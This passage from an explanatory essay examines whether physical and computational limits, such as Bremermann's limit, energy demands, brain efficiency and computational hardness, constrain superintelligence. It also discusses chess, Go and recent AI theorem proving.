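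Even a large gain in effective compute may not produce a mind that is greater to the same degree. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that several recent models of self-improving AI measure efficiency because intelligence is so hard to measure. In such a model, a tenfold gain means the same hardware can run ten times as many AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He says researchers still need to model an actual intelligence explosion.

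Ord also expects the fastest growth to end once developers can no longer shorten the time one AI system takes to produce its successor. That could happen while hardware is still far below any physical limit.

### The energy objection

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy rules out superintelligence on present semiconductor technology. They estimate its power demand with what they call the Erasi equation:

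E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains the machine must outdo, and s is the required margin. They set G at eight billion, because human achievements come from groups, and s at three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

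The result depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating ten million neurons required 270 kilowatts, which they scaled up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. From this they put the brain's advantage at 9×10^8, although dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts gives only about a quarter of that. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiplied by that factor to get 2.7×10^13.

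The equation then gives 7.8×10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Exceeding a single brain by a factor of three would take 9.7×10^14 watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

These figures are for simulating the brain's biology, which a machine may not need to do in order to think. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They argue that a machine must do as much computation as a brain whatever its design, that leaving out biological detail might reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand, and that clever programs are too inflexible to count as intelligent. But they assume that all the molecular activity in a neuron is computation that a mind needs. By their equation, matching even one human would take 270 times the generating capacity of the United States. Yet AI systems already help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to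 improve them, as Ord describes, using a small fraction of the world's electricity.

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and a chip performs 10^13 per joule, the chip needs 100 watts to match the brain, which makes f about 8. Outperforming one brain by a factor of three then takes 300 watts, and outperforming all eight billion human brains by the same factor takes 2.4×10^12 watts, twice the generating capacity of the United States. If the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, outperforming one brain by a factor of three takes 300 kilowatts. The chip efficiency assumed here is optimistic, because chips reach their peak efficiency only with low-precision arithmetic, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the efficiency of sustained scientific computing two to three orders of magnitude lower. Even so, the results weaken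 the claim that superintelligence would exceed the energy supply of a large industrial nation under any reasonable assumptions.

The objection concerns what engineers can build now. Stiefel and Coggan don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines modelled on biology, perhaps made of organic molecules, could overcome the energy problem. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, regards it as an open question how closely hardware must resemble the brain to match its efficiency, robustness and adaptability. Engineers will need synthetic biology to copy those qualities if they depend heavily on living cells.

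### How efficient is the brain?

Another objection is that the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, which leaves little room for improvement. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit, in line with the table above. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, replied that Yudkowsky had misread Landauer's principle. He argued that a synapse performs an analog multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that most of the energy goes to sending signals along connections. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post written in response, rejects his conclusion.

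Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) finds that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It estimates that the brain performs up to 6.24×10^18 operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits, as if neurons worked with double-precision numbers. It also counts only the roughly three watts it attributes to computing and communication. The table above assumes 10^15 operations per second, ten bit erasures per operation and the full 20 watts. Those three choices explain the whole difference between a factor of 1.26 and one of about 700,000. Double precision is hard to justify for signals as noisy as those of neurons, so the larger gap is more plausible, though its exact size is uncertain.

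Some of Cannell's points do narrow the gap. The minimum of kT ln 2 applies to an erasure done very slowly, and a fast, reliable one takes more energy. If it took 50 times as much, the six orders of magnitude would shrink to about four. Sending signals also takes energy, but the amount depends on the design of the connections, whereas Landauer's minimum applies to any device that erases a bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of Landauer's kind as reference points far beyond current hardware. It adds that comparisons of efficiency mean little unless researchers agree on where the system ends and which uses of energy to include.

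Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, it would not set the limit on intelligence. The food our ancestors could find and the need for heads small enough to be born constrained the brain's evolution, but neither constrains a machine. A 20-megawatt data centre can perform a million times as many operations as a 20-watt brain of the same efficiency. If Cannell is right, a machine that computes far more than a person will need a great deal of power, but it can still be built.

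## Does the limit show that brute-force search cannot produce superior intelligence?

A machine with far more computing power than a brain still needs a method for using that power to solve problems. Bremermann concluded that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that people would have to find better methods. He thought faster computers would be a great help in practice, but that for these problems the machines of 1962 were already about as fast as they would ever be.

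Bremermann's conclusion is about brute-force search, not machines in general. Whether it also limits intelligence depends on how much better than brute force other methods can be.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

Bremermann's standard example is finding the highest-scoring combination of n yes/no variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion for 30 variables and 10^90 for 300. He judged the 300-variable search impossible, but by his own figures it is barely possible. At one bit per combination, an Earth-mass computer running at the limit would finish within 100 million years. With 309 variables, the search needs more than 10^93 bits and becomes transcomputational.

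Each added variable doubles the work of a brute-force search, so even a much faster machine can handle only a few more variables. The brain is about 35 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit, but a machine 10^35 times faster can search only about 116 more variables in the same time, because 2^116 is roughly 10^35.

Encryption keys show the same effect. An attacker who knows no better method must try keys until one works. An Earth-mass computer at the limit processes about 8×10^74 bits per second, so it could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes if each trial took one bit of processing. A real trial involves processing at least the 256 bits of the key, which raises the time to about ten hours. For a 512-bit key, even one bit per trial would mean close to 10^72 years. Using the longer key takes little extra computation and rules out brute force, although a flaw in the cipher could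 still let an attacker in.

Even a modest system, such as a circuit with 309 yes/no inputs, crosses the threshold, so nobody can test it on every combination of inputs. Engineers instead test such systems on samples or on typical and critical cases, as Fischer (2018) notes in *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*.

Evolution was Bremermann's main example of a search that succeeded without trying every possibility. He counted about 10,000 human genes and supposed that each came in two versions, which gives about 10^3000 combinations. All life on Earth can have processed at most 10^93 bits, so evolution produced human intelligence after trying only a tiny fraction of those combinations. It could do so because natural selection keeps improvements and builds on them.

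A process that changes one variable at a time gets stuck where no single change helps, even if changing two together would. Bremermann suspected that sexual reproduction helps organisms get past such points, and he tested the idea on a computer by combining partial solutions. This worked well on problems with up to four variables, but with eight, the whole population drifted in one direction and stopped improving. He also cited an attempt by R. M. Friedberg to evolve a very simple program, which took 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. He expected progress to require heuristics, by which he meant any method or principle that eliminates unpromising possibilities.

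### Ashby: searching and selecting

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1964 he introduced Bremermann's limit to the field, rounding the total up to 10^100. According to Fischer, his example was a 20-by-20 array of lamps, which has about 10^120 on/off patterns. He asked what systems theorists should do when their problems are so much larger than any resources they could have.

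Bremermann's limit seemed to make some systems impossible to control as well as to analyze. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct states as the system it controls. Ranulph Glanville, a later cyberneticist, argued that a teacher therefore cannot strictly control even a school class, in which 30 pupils with a billion brain states each have 10^270 possible combined states.

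Fischer replies that controlling a system doesn't require going through all its states. His computer screen has 2,880 by 1,880 pixels with 30 bits of colour each. The number of possible pictures has almost 49 million digits, yet the computer picks one 60 times per second, using only about 160 million bits to specify each. Experts solve a Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, although going through all its configurations at one turn per second would take 100 times the age of the universe.

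Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits if each bit halves the number of candidates, as a good question does in a guessing game. Brute force takes about N steps. For 300 yes/no variables, the halving method needs 300 well-chosen answers, while brute force needs about 10^90 trials. Ashby's version of the limit uses the logarithmic count. In his journal for 1965, he put the largest physically possible selection at one item out of 10 to the power of 10^47.

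The logarithm also fits Ashby's view of intelligence. *What is an intelligent machine?* describes intelligence as the power of appropriate selection, and argues that neither people nor machines can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. Ashby thought machines could be as intelligent as their makers pleased within that bound. But a searcher gets close to log₂ N only by knowing enough about the problem to rule out many candidates at once. If the problem has no pattern, brute force may be the only method.

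### Chess and Go

Bremermann used the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's estimate that chess has 10^120 possible sequences of moves. At one bit per sequence, listing them all would require 10^120 bits, 27 orders of magnitude more than 10^93.

A better algorithm can make the search feasible within the limit. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an option already examined. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the number of sequences, or 10^60. An Earth-mass computer running at the limit would need a tiny fraction of a second for that search.

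Many sequences also lead to the same position. John Tromp, a computer scientist, estimated from random samples that chess has about 4.8×10^44 legal positions. A table marking each as a win, a draw or a loss would take about 10^45 bits. At the memory density of Lloyd's laptop, it would fit into less than a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. So physics does not obviously rule out perfect chess. Building such a table by brute force is still far beyond present engineering, because a machine that processed 10^18 positions per second would need more than 10^19 years to examine them all.

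Playing chess better than any human takes much less computation than searching every possible game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while examining about 200 million positions per second. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero defeated Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero had learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself.

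Go is a harder test because it has about 10^170 legal positions, so even a table of them would be transcomputational. DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. A machine can therefore handle a problem better than any person even when solving it completely would be transcomputational.

### Dreyfus on simulating the brain

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the limit against a different route to machine intelligence, simulating the physics of the brain. Some defenders of AI had argued that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does, because the brain obeys the laws of physics and a computer can solve the equations of physics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus answered that the necessary calculations might be physically impossible. He wrote that Bremermann "has shown" that no system can exceed the limit, although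 the passage he then quoted contains the words "If our conjecture is true".

Even if the conjecture is true, the inference is weak. The limit also applies to brains, and it is about 4×10^24 times higher for an Earth-mass computer than for a brain. If the brain actually performs about 10^15 operations per second, that computer could use nearly 10^60 bits of processing to imitate each operation.

Simulation could still fail if the computation it required grew exponentially with the size of the brain. In quantum mechanics, a full description of n two-state particles can require 2ⁿ numbers, so an ordinary computer that had to store them all would face a transcomputational task at 309 particles. A brain has about 10^26 atoms. Dreyfus's conclusion would hold for ordinary computers if thought depended on a quantum state that spanned much of the brain and there were no shortcut for simulating it.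 A quantum computer could avoid the problem because its parts can be in such states. Neuroscientists generally model neurons without such states, and the detailed simulation that Stiefel and Coggan scaled up to a human brain would require a lot of computation, but far less than a planet-sized computer could provide.

Dreyfus added that the speed of light would slow a larger computer down. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth, while neurons signal within milliseconds, so a simulation spread over the whole planet might run slower than a living brain, but the delay would not make it impossible. AI researchers were writing programs that worked directly on information about the world. They were not trying to solve the brain's physical equations, as Dreyfus himself stressed, and his main objections to their programs don't rely on Bremermann's limit.

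### Changing the problem

In *Transcomputational Problems*, the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan discuss why the limit "is not a limit". They first suggest changing the algorithm. Brute force cannot test whether even a moderately large number is prime, but other methods can do so quickly. They also retell a story from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose first program was meant to move a knight across a chessboard so that it visited every square once. He realized before running it that trying every move would take about 10^25 years. A nineteenth-century rule, which always moves the knight to the square with the fewest onward moves, usually finds a route immediately.

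The determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, is a more extreme example. By definition, the determinant of a 100-by-100 table is the sum of about 10^158 products, so calculating it directly from the definition is transcomputational. The method taught in a first linear algebra course gives exactly the same answer in fewer than a million arithmetic steps.

When no fast exact method exists, Lipton and Regan suggest either accepting an answer that is close to the best or changing the problem. Real data often has structure that the general problem lacks. For instance, a road network can be drawn almost without crossings, which makes many questions about it easier to answer.

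They also list quantum computing among the things Bremermann missed. Quantum computers need fewer steps for some tasks. Lov Grover's search algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, which roughly doubles the number of yes/no variables a search can cover. For a 512-bit key, it reduces 10^154 trials to about 10^77 steps. Those steps must run in sequence, however, so dividing the search among a million machines makes it only a thousand times faster. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method does substantially better on a search without structure. The larger quantum gains, such as those from Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, come from exploiting a problem's structure.

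### The argument from computational hardness

A current sceptical argument relies on a mathematical limit instead of a physical one. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye points out that the number of possible solutions to scheduling, planning and simulation problems grows exponentially as the problems get larger. A superintelligence might search them with better heuristics than ours, but it could not change how hard the problems are. Raye argues that this holds for every possible reasoner if P is not equal to NP.

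P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody had published a proof as of late November 2026, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes the question as unsolved. Much encryption depends on the answer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that a solution could endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets, though only a practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would do that.

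Mathematicians have proved, without assuming anything about P and NP, that some problems are hard. Lipton and Regan cite Larry Stockmeyer's result about a certain class of logical formulas short enough to fit in 640 characters. Any circuit that decides all of them must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Lipton and Regan add that a small algorithm might still decide every formula that anyone could produce.

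A further result came in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is defined like the determinant except that no products are subtracted. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size. The best known method needs roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table, so an Earth-mass computer could easily handle a 100-by-100 table but not one with 309 rows.

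It is less certain how fast the work has to grow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, is that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis, as Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports. Earlier methods already guaranteed a time of about 1.31ⁿ for n variables, which moves the 10^93 threshold from 309 variables to nearly 800. If the disproof holds, there are algorithms with a base as close to 1 as one likes. They could still be useless in practice if they have large fixed overheads, and P may still differ from NP.

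Even a proof that P ≠ NP would apply only to the hardest cases as problems grow, so typical cases could still be easy. Engineers checking chip designs generate logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and programs already solve them because the formulas are full of patterns. People face the same hard problems, so a machine that can't always find the best schedule can still outperform us by finding a better one than we do. Raye accepts much of this, and expects that better use of the computing power now on Earth could yield enormous amounts of new knowledge.

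### Theorem proving since 1962

Bremermann wrote that the speed of future supercomputers would not resolve the difficulties of theorem proving, because the number of possible lines of argument grows exponentially. Six years earlier, the logician Kurt Gödel had raised the opposite possibility in a letter to von Neumann. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could entirely take over mathematicians' work on yes/no questions.

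AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture came shortly after its proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. 凤凰网 reports that the paper on Valiant's conjecture is 70 pages long, names no human author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later and used a different approach.

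None of these proofs can have come from brute force. OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical obstacle in number theory, do not exist was eight pages long, and the mathematician Ben Green cut it to five, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). A five-page proof has well over 10,000 characters. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are already more than 10^93 possible texts of 63 characters, about one line, so a program that tried texts in order would never get past the first line or two.

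The models must therefore have relied on guidance, much of it from people. They learned from existing mathematics which steps tend to be worth trying. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that, in one case, OpenAI's agents reached a solution in 88 hours by building on earlier human research. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that time went into informed judgement and how much into trial and error, but any trial and error covered a tiny, well-chosen part of the possibilities.

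The amount of computation supports the same conclusion. Even if the agents had a million chips, each performing 10^16 operations per second at ten bits per operation, they would have processed only about 3×10^28 bits in 88 hours. Adding the 10^29 operations that Forethought assumed for training GPT-6 raises the total to about 10^30 bits, which is 63 orders of magnitude below 10^93.

Bremermann was thus right that theorem proving would need more than speed. A 1962 computer that performed a million operations per second was ten orders of magnitude slower than one of these chips, but that speedup lets an exhaustive search cover only 33 more yes/no variables. Faster hardware still mattered a great deal, because training a model takes an enormous amount of computation. A program that uses a thousand times more computation to try candidates can cover ten more variables. It can gain far more by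 using the extra computation to learn which candidates to try, and Bremermann's limit doesn't determine how much.
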